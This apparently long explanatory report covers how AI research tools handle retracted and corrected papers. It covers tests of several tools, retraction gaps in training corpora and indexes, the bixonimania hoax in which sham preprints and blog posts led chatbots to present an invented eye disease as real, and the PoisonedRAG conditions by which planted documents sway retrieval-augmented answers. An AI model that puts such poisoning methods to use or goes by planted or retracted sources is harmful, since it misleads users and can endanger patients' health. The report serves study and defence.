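Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the test was repeated in August, it cited five of the papers, down from 18. This is good evidence that much of the problem lay in the data, although other things may have changed in the two months between tests. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, so it could miss any retraction not recorded there. Ai2 said its tool did not automatically detect retracted papers.

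Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compared how tools handled a famous retraction and an obscure one. The famous paper, on mentorship in science, had drawn criticism in other journals, on Retraction Watch and on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on papers. The obscure one had a single Retraction Watch post and one PubPeer comment. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, reports these results:

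| Tool | Famous retraction | Obscure retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Mentioned | Summarised the paper without a warning |
| Undermind | Summarised the paper without a warning | Mentioned |
| Primo Research Assistant | Summarised the paper without a warning | Summarised the paper without a warning |
| Elicit | Mentioned | Did not find the paper |
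| SciSpace | Summarised the paper without a warning | Found the paper only after heavy filtering |
| scite assistant | Summarised the paper without a warning | Found the paper only when Tay supplied it |

The two Deep Research modes search the open web, where they found the Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. Ai2 ScholarQA probably identified the famous retraction from later papers that discussed it, and no such papers existed for the obscure one. Undermind's record for the obscure paper had the word "RETRACTED" in its title, but its record for the famous paper did not. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but the test shows that the same tool can pass or fail depending on what others have written about a retraction.

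Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers lower, which would explain why the obscure one was so hard to find. Scopus AI left the famous paper out entirely. For a physician, this omission is safer than a summary without a warning, but someone who already relies on the trial would not learn that it had been retracted.

The library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, tested three AI tools on a breast cancer paper retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's site both displayed prominent warnings. According to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, Consensus returned the paper without a warning, though it linked to the publisher's page. Elicit's summary had no warning either, but the text underneath contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout. SciSpace's chat function had read only an old stored copy of the paper. When the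 librarians asked it whether the journal had retracted the paper, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

### Nine free tools and five questions

The most systematic test of tools in ordinary use appeared in May 2026. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tried the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, of which ten were the most cited on Retraction Watch's list and five were the most recently retracted when they made their selection. For each paper, they asked five questions:

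1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Has the paper been retracted?
5. Why was it retracted?

The first two questions test whether a tool mentions a retraction without being asked, and the fourth tests whether it identifies one. The team asked each question twice to see whether the answers changed.

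| Tool | Overviews that used the paper without a warning (of 15) | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Consensus | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 6 | 0 | 8 |
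| SciSpace | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace are built for research, yet none got all five answers right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases that are not updated often enough.

In the table, Consensus and Claude each used the retracted paper without a warning in six overviews, so they did equally well on the opening questions. Claude then got the remaining questions right for seven of the other nine papers, while Consensus did so for none. The research tools therefore fell behind mostly when the user named the paper. This may be partly because a chat function that can read only a stored file, like the one the New York librarians found in SciSpace, would fail the question about retraction every time.

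An answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without using the word "retracted" counted as wrong, and a tool got credit for a paper only if it answered all five questions correctly. If a tool answered each question correctly 88 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right for only about 53 percent of papers, which was ChatGPT 5's score. Requiring the word "retracted" is defensible for the direct question, because "controversial" does not tell a physician that a journal has withdrawn a trial. But the headline score does not distinguish a tool that fails one question from a tool that fails all five.

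The scoring of overviews, by contrast, was lenient, since a tool got full marks if it never mentioned the retracted paper. Copilot's low error count might mean that it screened out retracted papers or that it failed to find them. The team later checked how well the tools found comparable sound papers from keywords. The success rate reached 90 percent in some cases, but the tools had been updated by then, so the check does not show which explanation is right.

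Fifteen papers are too few to rank the better tools. ChatGPT 5 got 8 of 15 correct, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent, and it led Claude by only one paper. The six general chatbots completed 36 of 90 sets and the three research tools completed none of 45, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance. Thirteen of the fifteen papers were medical, so the results might differ in physics or economics.

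Paid versions may also have done better. The team tested the July 2025 version of Consensus, probably before the company's new retraction data took effect.

The study also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, on the papers in its field. The tool did well on overviews but poorly when asked to identify retracted papers.

### Knowing of a retraction and leaving it out

Tay uploaded a retracted paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from the user's own documents. When he asked for a summary, all three gave one without warning that the paper was retracted. According to Tay, the tools often miss the stamp unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted.

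Asking directly whether a paper has been retracted can help at several stages of answering, starting with the search. An agent asked "Do statins help people over 75?" searches for statins and age, and the search engine ranks papers by how well they match those words. A retracted trial matches as well as it did before the retraction. If the user instead asks "Has this trial been retracted?", the agent searches for the title together with the word "retracted", which can bring up the journal's notice or a news story for the agent to use in its answer.

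The warning can also get lost between the index and the model if a database stores a paper's status in a separate field and the software passes the model only the title and abstract. Tay found that scite and Primo both labelled the famous paper as retracted in their search results, but their generated answers summarised it without a warning. Undermind succeeded with the obscure paper because the label was part of the title, which reached the model.

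Even if the warning reaches the model, a request for a summary gives it no particular reason to mention the paper's status. The stamped copies illustrate this, though the evidence is weaker for o3, which can search the web and may have looked the paper up when asked directly. NotebookLM uses only the uploaded file, so the stamp was the only likely source of its information about the paper's status.

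The position of a notice seems to matter as well. Thelwall's set of MDPI papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three offline models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. A word in the title is harder to overlook than a watermark that software has to extract from a PDF, and Thelwall had asked about retraction in the prompt anyway.

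A question can affect what an offline model recalls, even though the model has no search to redirect. Papers that cited a finding before its retraction repeat the finding many times, while the retraction may appear in only a few places or none. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that most retracted papers in one large collection had no accompanying mention of the retraction. Thelwall suggests that models may forget most retractions, or may store them but seldom recall them when given a title and abstract.

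### What is known about newer models

ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers as of October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked it whether there was any trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It called a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, although the journal had retracted it in April 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a molecule that regulates immune responses. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, but the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

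The user asked for trustworthy research in both questions. The retractions were also more than two years old, so delays in updating an index are unlikely to explain the failure. But McIntosh and Agrawal do not report the model version, whether it searched the web, or how many questions they tried. Their examples show that the failure still occurs, but not how often.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic test of models released since the middle of the year. The newest chatbot that Labenbacher's team tested, ChatGPT 5, came out in August 2025. Its successors are much better at using tools and running long searches, so the 2025 error rates may not apply to them.

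Recent models have little trouble interpreting a retraction notice once they have it. *Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of language in fraudulent papers, used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 to sort 16,663 notices by whether they described fraud. The models disagreed on only 297, which Claude Opus 5.5 decided. They would be unlikely to agree this often if either frequently misunderstood the notices, though both can be wrong where they agree.

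Newer agents probably mention more retractions without being asked because they search more widely, as the Deep Research modes already did in Tay's tests. Wider searching helps only if someone has labelled or written about the retraction somewhere the agent can reach.

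## Whether corrections and retraction notices reach the model

A retraction notice can reach a language model through its training text or through the records and papers an agent retrieves while answering. Sébastien Gracia examined both routes in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, published in October 2026. The study is preregistered, meaning Gracia recorded the questions, methods and pass marks for each step before running it.

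### Retracted papers in a training corpus

peS2o is a public collection of scientific papers that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023 for training language models. Gracia searched it for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, matching them by title and year. About 12,200 were there, roughly one in three. In health and biology the share was 48 percent. For 145 of the papers, Gracia looked for any mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus and found none for 115 of them, or 79 percent. Most of these papers would therefore go into a model's training as if they were still in good standing.

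The harm this does depends on why the journal retracted the paper. Journals gave errors or unreliable results as a reason for retracting 27 percent of the matched papers, and a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated papers) or manipulated peer review for 22 percent. But they cited plagiarism in 11 percent of the notices and duplicate publication in 10 percent, and a plagiarised paper can still be accurate.

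The leading AI companies do not publish their training data, so the share of unmarked retractions in it is unknown. The data probably includes news stories about famous retractions, which would fit Thelwall's finding that offline models identified some well-known cases and missed most others.

Six of the study's quality checks failed, including one on this count, in which only 25 of 30 sampled matches were correct. Gracia kept the matching rule and tested it on 150 new cases. It was correct in 145, and Gracia lowered the estimate to allow for the errors. An attempt to count later citations in peS2o failed completely because the corpus contains almost no reference lists.

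Anthropic's Claude did nearly all the reading and judging. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the legal corrections were, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both saw Claude's classifications before giving their own. The only human reviewer, a law student, checked a few examples. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and has filed patent applications. Loxyn could benefit if AI developers came to see missing corrections as a problem. These are good reasons to want a replication, though the count of retracted papers depends less on Claude's judgment than the legal results do.

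### Flagged in the index, still cited

Gracia also randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had records for 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. Yet 212 of the 397, or 53 percent, were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

The retraction notices for these papers had reached the index. They seem to get lost afterwards, when someone copies a paper or a reference without its retraction status. An author who cites from a saved PDF or another article's reference list never queries OpenAlex. Someone who builds a training corpus from the text of papers, without their retraction status, does much the same thing on a larger scale.

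However, the contrast is weaker than it looks. Gracia's list of retracted papers came from Retraction Watch, which also supplies OpenAlex's retraction data. The 392 flags therefore show that OpenAlex copies that list well, not that it covers nearly every retraction. Gracia checked the flags in October 2026, and many of the citing authors had probably finished writing before OpenAlex added them. The 53 percent also includes papers with only one late citation. The median was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

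Gracia tried to find out how later papers had used the retracted ones, but this check also failed, mainly because publishers' websites blocked Claude. Claude could confirm 24 of 32 citations. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The sample is too small to give a rate, but the result agrees with earlier research. Bakker (2025) reported in a talk for the US National Academies, *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, that only about 5 percent of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

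Later papers that repeat retracted results are a problem for research agents because they carry no retraction notice. If a 2025 review repeats the result of a retracted statin trial, an agent can take the figure from the review without retrieving the trial. If the agent then checked its own references for retractions, it would find nothing wrong, because it cited only the review.

### What models do with a label

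Gracia used European Union law, rather than retracted papers, to test whether models can use a correction once they have it. When an EU act contains a mistake, the EU publishes a corrigendum with the correct wording but leaves the original text online. EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law for training models, lacked 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test and still had the wrong text in those places.

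With Claude's help, Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected versions, and put them to five models, ranging from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, without supplying any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 percent gave neither version. Of the other 127, 57 (45 percent) gave the original, erroneous version. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 60 percent. On a rule about plastics that touch food, all five models answered that a certain test was optional, as in the original text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

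Only one answer in 295 admitted that the model did not know, although the short prompt may have pushed the models to answer.

Gracia could not show that the errors came from the training data. A model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources preferred the wrong wording no more often than the general model it was built from.

Next, Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one was correct and currently applied:

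| What the models saw | Chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| Both passages | 53.4% |
| Both passages, with the name of the act and the location of the text | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage dated and labelled as original or corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models did little better than chance, and the four larger ones mostly chose whichever passage came second. With labels, those four chose correctly in 99 to 100 percent of cases, while Mistral 7B did so in 65 percent. This result depends less on Claude's judgment, since each answer was either A or B.

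The models could evidently tell little from a passage's wording about whether it was still valid. The same is probably true of a retracted trial, whose text may look like that of any other trial. But the labelled test was easy, because the prompt asked which version applied and the label nearly gave the answer. A research agent usually has only one version of a paper, and its user has not asked about the paper's status. A label may not be enough in that case, since Tay's chatbots summarised the stamped paper without a warning. Gracia also put the labels in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether adding them to training data would work.

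### Indexes that disagree about what is retracted

Whether an agent learns that a paper was retracted may depend on which index it checks. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. The combined list had 49,924 DOIs, of which only 3 percent appeared in all four sources. Much of this gap arises because no index covers every journal. But Scopus also lacked a retraction label for 32 percent of the listed items it covered, Crossref for 7 percent and Web of Science for 4 percent. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* later compared 11 databases, again allowing for differences in coverage, and still found low agreement.

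In medicine, the number of retractions an agent can detect depends heavily on which database it uses. In *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, Bakker, Reardon and colleagues used a list from Retraction Watch to test how many retracted items could be found using each database's own labels. PubMed's labels found 94.6 percent of the retracted items in that database, compared with 40.6 percent for Embase.com and 34 percent for PsycINFO, a psychology database. Embase was one of the fallbacks that IQWiG considered in case PubMed closed. An agent that switched to Embase and relied on its labels would lose more than half of the retraction warnings that PubMed provides. The better of two purpose-built searches found between 74.6 and 96.9 percent of retracted items, depending on the database.

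Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a retracted paper with the notice that retracts it. When researchers in the 2023 study checked 201 listed items by hand, they found 115 retracted papers and 59 notices. *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), by the private firm Tesseract Academy, found this error throughout OpenAlex. Europe PMC labels papers and notices separately. Of the 19,803 notices it identifies, OpenAlex marks 96 percent as retracted research and Crossref marks under 1 percent, according to the firm.

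An agent that told OpenAlex to leave out retracted works would therefore also lose nearly all the notices that explain the retractions. Tesseract found that Crossref, Retraction Watch, OpenAlex and Europe PMC agree on only 19 percent of the 137,243 DOIs that at least one of them marks as retracted. OpenAlex's error lowers that figure, because about 40,000 of those DOIs are notices it mislabels. Europe PMC also lowers it, because it covers mainly the life sciences and so cannot mark most retracted engineering papers.

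Crossref has false labels too. Si, Salami and Schneider (2025), in *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Phrases Among Different Journals in Crossref Data*, examined 9,937 DOIs that Crossref listed as retracted and the three other indexes did not. They suspect that many of these are notices or corrections. Crossref's labels can also change. It marked 208 DOIs as retracted in April 2023 but no longer did in July 2024, according to *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023*. An agent that saves the result of a check should repeat the check later.

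A typo can hide a retraction from software. Elsevier's record for one paper gives the update type as "retration". A person would see that the paper's title begins with "RETRACTED", but a program that looks for "retraction" in the update type would miss it. Tesseract Academy found 22 update types that Crossref's rules do not allow, though they affected only 365 of about 475,000 records. More often, the retraction notice has the same DOI as the paper, as in about a quarter of Crossref's retraction records. An agent following the link to learn why the paper was retracted would arrive back at the paper, or at whatever page the publisher had put in its place.

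### Titles, watermarks and old copies

NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, completed in June 2024, recommends that publishers add "RETRACTED:" to the start of a retracted paper's title. The colon prevents confusion with papers on subjects such as retracted teeth. Publishers should also stamp the PDF, print the retraction date on its first page, link the paper and the notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. They should tell the databases that received the original paper about the retraction, and those databases should display the new status and include it in their APIs.

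A warning in the title is more likely to reach the model than one in a separate status field. But NISO's practice is voluntary, and it has fewer provisions for expressions of concern. Publishers generally don't change the title or stamp the PDF of a paper that has one, so an agent is more likely to miss an expression of concern than a retraction.

A publisher also cannot mark a copy as retracted once someone has downloaded it or posted it elsewhere. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, a study of retracted COVID-19 papers, found that a high proportion remained available without any mark. It advises authors to track down every copy, including those on preprint servers and on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers share papers. Few authors have much incentive to do this for a retracted paper.

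Preprints are a particular risk for agents. When a paywall blocks the journal version of a trial, an agent may well read the free preprint instead. If the journal later retracts the trial, the preprint often does not show it. In *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, fewer than half of the preprints of retracted papers clearly showed the retraction. For a warning to appear, the journal must register the retraction with Crossref, and the preprint server must link the preprint to the journal article and keep checking the article's record.

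This checking can be automated. According to *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot*, NLM checks daily for retracted journal articles, including those with preprints in PubMed. It also checks weekly for preprints that their authors have withdrawn, and adds the new status to the title.

Europe PMC does something similar for withdrawn preprints, but only where it has the full text. *Europe PMC in 2023* explains that no central source provides this information, so its staff rely on a partly automated process. The same preprint could therefore appear as withdrawn in one index and as an ordinary preprint in another.

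### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a common source for model training and web search, and it can repeat a finding long after the journal has retracted it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. In 28.4 percent of cases, the Wikipedia article mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 71.6 percent needed repair and stayed in place for a median of 3.68 years. Editors had added most of these before the retraction, but they added 20.1 percent of all the citations afterwards, without a warning.

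That figure measures what an ordinary reader sees. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only when someone removed it or put a warning in the body of the article. They did not count the tags that the automated program RetractionBot adds to reference lists. An agent could see such a tag much sooner, unless its software strips out the references before passing the page to the model.

Editors repaired citations faster after RetractionBot tagged them, which suggests that automatic flags help even when a person has to make the final edit. They were slower to repair citations of papers that other researchers had cited often. Shi and colleagues suggest that such papers look authoritative and are harder to challenge. If so, the most influential retracted papers may also stay on Wikipedia longest.

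### Why corrections are harder to convey

A retraction applies to a whole paper, so one word in the title can convey it, but a correction may change only a sentence or a number. To use a correction, an agent has to find which passage changed and what it now says, then determine whether the change affects its answer. Suppose a journal corrects a table in one of the statin trials, raising the number of deaths among patients over 75 from 40 to 52. The paper is not retracted, and its title and abstract may stay the same. An agent with the old PDF would report 40 deaths, and a check for retractions would not catch the error.

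The systems that distribute notices do less for corrections. NISO left corrections and errata out of its practice, although it suggests that its minimum requirements may be relevant to them. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) counted 46,087 retractions by ten publishers in the Retraction Watch Database but only 790 corrections. Corrections may still be common, since retractions appear to make up only about a sixth of Crossref's roughly 475,000 update records, and many of the rest are probably corrections.

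OpenAlex's retraction field is yes-or-no, so it cannot record a correction. Hauschke and Nazarovets found that OpenAlex had once marked some corrected papers as retracted, including the one that introduced a widely used PCR test for the COVID-19 virus. The journal had made only minor corrections to that paper. Once OpenAlex removed the false label, the field no longer distinguished the paper from one that had never been corrected.

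Journals have sometimes retracted one figure or finding and left the rest of the paper in place. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, now discourages these partial retractions because readers cannot easily tell which parts are still reliable. For existing ones, NISO recommends following its practice for full retractions where feasible, which includes adding "RETRACTED:" to the title. However, NLM files partial retractions as errata, so an agent that relied on the publisher's title could reject the whole paper, while one that checked only PubMed's retraction label could accept all of it.

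Some journals retract a flawed paper and publish a revised version. NISO recommends that search services rank the revised version above the retracted one. Without that ranking, an agent that discards retracted papers could miss a sound analysis of the same trial.

The legal corrections in Gracia's experiment were easier to use than many scientific ones because nearly all gave both the wrong words and their replacement, whereas a journal's notice may say only that a table contained errors. The legal corrections still varied widely in importance. In a random sample of 100, Claude judged that 46 changed something serious, such as a figure, the meaning of a rule or the cases it covers. The number falls to 20 without the changes to which cases a rule covers, the group Gracia considers most debatable. If scientific corrections are similarly mixed, an agent that rejected every corrected paper would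 lose many sound ones, and one that ignored corrections would sometimes report a number the journal had already replaced.

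## Bixonimania: an invented disease that chatbots described as real

An agent that checks every source for a retraction notice can still rely on a false paper that nobody has challenged yet. In spring 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and described it in blog posts and two sham preprints. Several popular chatbots later described the condition as real, and a peer-reviewed article cited the invented research. The case became widely known in April 2026, when Chris Stokel-Walker reported it in *Nature* under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real".

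Osmanovic Thunström teaches students, most of them in health fields, how language models work. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted an example that let students trace a false claim from the web into a chatbot's answers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team posts about bixonimania on Medium, a blogging site |
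| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes an article that mentions the disease |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

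### Preprints that admit to being fiction

Both preprints appeared on Preprints.org, a free server that the publisher MDPI supports. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) describes software that finds the condition, a pink discolouration of the eyelids, in photographs. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 people lived with a blue lamp for four weeks and their eyelids became 15 percent more pigmented.

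Anyone who read either text closely would have noticed the joke. The results section of the first contains the remark that 92 percent accuracy is impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". The funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, and the first preprint includes thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". The disease's name was also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

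The abstract of the first preprint contains none of these jokes. It presents bixonimania as a rare disorder that affects about 1 in 90,000 people. A specialist might have noticed that it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The second abstract contains a clearer clue, as it reports a stronger effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", although the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Osmanovic Thunström expected the clues to alert a human reader, but a program that fetched only the first preprint's abstract would have found very little to suggest that the disease was invented.

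The server's screening did not stop the preprints either. Preprints.org approved *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* ten days after receiving it and filed it under artificial intelligence, so whoever checked it may have known little about skin disease. The second preprint went online two days after submission. Both received DOIs, as all preprints on the server do.

### What the chatbots told users

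In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Perplexity, an AI search engine, also treated it as real.

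Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and that they suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out likelier causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. Someone who asked a single question about sore eyes would probably not have been told about bixonimania.

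Nearly two years later, in March 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe, accurate medical information. Two contradictory answers neither confirm nor refute that. The model version may have changed between them, or ChatGPT may have searched the web for only one of them. Chatbots' answers also vary by chance.

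Several chatbots began to correctly describe the disease as invented after *Nature*'s story. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because a search for the name now brings up news reports about the hoax. A fair retest would need a different invented disease.

### The citation in *Cureus*

Dermatologists at a medical institute in northern India examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) found that patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens, with an average of 3.1 hours for mild cases and 6.6 for severe ones. The paper also described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way.

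The invented disease does not fit their patients, because the preprints describe pink eyelids and all 250 patients had brown, brownish-black or bluish-grey discolouration. But the sentence in *Cureus* resembles the abstract of the second preprint, which calls the condition recently identified, links it to blue light and asks for more research on mechanisms. Someone could have written that sentence after reading only the abstract.

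Some commentators blame AI for the citation. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, attributes the spread of the disease partly to researchers who relied on AI output. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, sees the case as a sign that some researchers let AI find references they never read. They may well be right, but neither source offers evidence about how the reference got into this article. The dermatologists could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search and read only the abstract.

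*Cureus* retracted the article sixteen months after publishing it, after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The measurements of the 250 patients did not depend on that reference, and a correction could have removed the sentence that cited it. But a retraction is harder to overlook, and three irrelevant references are a reason to doubt that the rest of the paper was written carefully.

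Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. If so, the false claim spread in a loop in which a chatbot repeats a sham preprint, a researcher who trusts the chatbot cites the preprint, and the new article serves as evidence for the next chatbot. An agent that required two sources for every claim could have counted the preprint and the *Cureus* article as independent, although the article got its information about the disease from the hoax.

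The article was also in PubMed Central. Its abstract does not mention bixonimania, so a PubMed search for the name would probably have missed it. A more thorough search of the full text would have found it, and so was riskier in this case.

The evidence confirms only the middle step of this loop, in which researchers cited invented research and a journal published the citation. Nobody appears to have compared chatbots' answers before and after November 2024, and it is unknown whether a chatbot led the dermatologists to the preprint. One article is also not enough to estimate how often reviewers miss such references. Osmanovic Thunström guesses that other authors also cited the preprints and that reviewers caught the citations.

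### Where the answers came from

Copilot's answer of 13 April 2024 cannot have come from the preprints, because the team submitted the first one two days later and it went online on 26 April. Reuther and Tangermann both write that chatbots began describing the disease within weeks of the preprints, which may be true of some answers but not of Copilot's 13 April answer.

The Medium posts are a more likely source, since they had been online for four weeks. They probably reached Copilot through web search, which it could do using Microsoft's Bing, because four weeks is very little time for a company to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model. Osmanovic Thunström had set out to illustrate a different route, through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that developers use as training data. Testing that route would require a model trained after the posts appeared,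 with its web search turned off.

Copilot may also have had no source. It wrote that bixonimania "is indeed" such a condition, which reads like agreement with something in the question. A chatbot that accepts a user's premise can produce a plausible description from an unfamiliar name and a hint about eyelids.

The experiment had no control that could separate these explanations, such as asking the same questions about a second invented disease that the team never mentioned online. If the chatbots had described only bixonimania, the planted texts would have been the likely cause, whereas describing both diseases would have meant they were going along with the questions.

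The conversations about symptoms are better evidence. A chatbot given a description of pink eyelids is very unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by chance. If the name had not come up earlier in the conversation, it must have come from the planted texts or from something that repeated them. This is good evidence that a handful of web pages can put an invented disease into a chatbot's answers. But the conversations are examples from one researcher, so they do not show how often chatbots fail this way or whether the preprints mattered more than the blog posts.

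Bixonimania also had no competing sources. Before the hoax became public, nearly every page that used the word came from the team or repeated its claims, so a search for it could return little except false documents, much as in the DeepStress runs where every document was false. By contrast, a sham preprint about statins in people over 75 would be one document among thousands, and an agent would have plenty of other evidence to check it against. Researchers measure how much genuine documents help by planting false ones among them in controlled attacks.

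Some medical questions resemble the bixonimania case, such as those about a new drug or a newly described disease. A real disease may also appear in only one or two papers at first, so an agent that dismissed every such disease would miss some real ones. In May 2024, a careful agent could have answered that the name appeared only in blog posts and two preprints without peer review, and that one preprint included an admission that everything in it was made up. The agent would have had to read past the abstract to find that admission.

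### The ethics of planting a false paper

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had consulted physicians and patients to make the hoax as harmless as possible. The imaginary disease was mild, the preprints were full of jokes, and she posted only a small amount of material. She also argued that others could use the same method maliciously, which is a reason to demonstrate the weakness before they exploit it.

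Some of the invented medical claims were still risky. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an infected eye who believed this might have bought glasses and put off seeing a doctor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry on bixonimania, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, classes the case as harm to health. However, an AI system wrote the entry, which does not identify anyone who was harmed.

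The experiment also affected people who had not agreed to take part. The dermatologists in India lost a publication, although they could have avoided this by reading the preprint they relied on. Users who asked a chatbot about their eyes became subjects without knowing it, and they could see the jokes only by looking up the source.

Reuther asks whether the preprints should have stayed online. By the end of April 2024 the team had seen several chatbots describe the disease as real, yet the second preprint remained public for nearly two years. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* three days after *Nature*'s story, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The delay did produce a finding, the citation in *Cureus*, which an earlier withdrawal might have prevented. But that citation put a false claim into the medical literature, and the risk to patients continued the whole time.

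Researchers can use a simulated search engine, as the DeepStress team did, to test how a model handles a false paper without publishing one. A simulation cannot show whether a real preprint server, search engine or journal would catch the paper, as Osmanovic Thunström had expected some filter to do. Anyone who repeats the experiment on the public web could at least decide in advance when to remove the papers.

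## Experiments with planted documents in AI search

Most false claims, unlike those in the bixonimania hoax, appear alongside true ones that contradict them. To measure how often AI systems repeat false claims in these conditions, researchers plant false documents among genuine ones. They add the documents to a local collection or to intercepted search results, so the public never sees them. The false documents usually promote one answer the attacker has chosen, but those Rousseau and colleagues generated for DeepStress contradicted one another.

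### Retrieved, then believed

A planted document changes an answer only if the system retrieves it for the user's question and the model then bases its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derived these two conditions for an early attack on RAG.

The retrieval condition is that the system retrieves the planted document for the question. Many RAG systems convert the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then give the model only the few documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The generation condition is that the model produces the attacker's answer when given only the planted document. A document can meet one condition without the other, for example by matching the question closely but containing no convincing answer.

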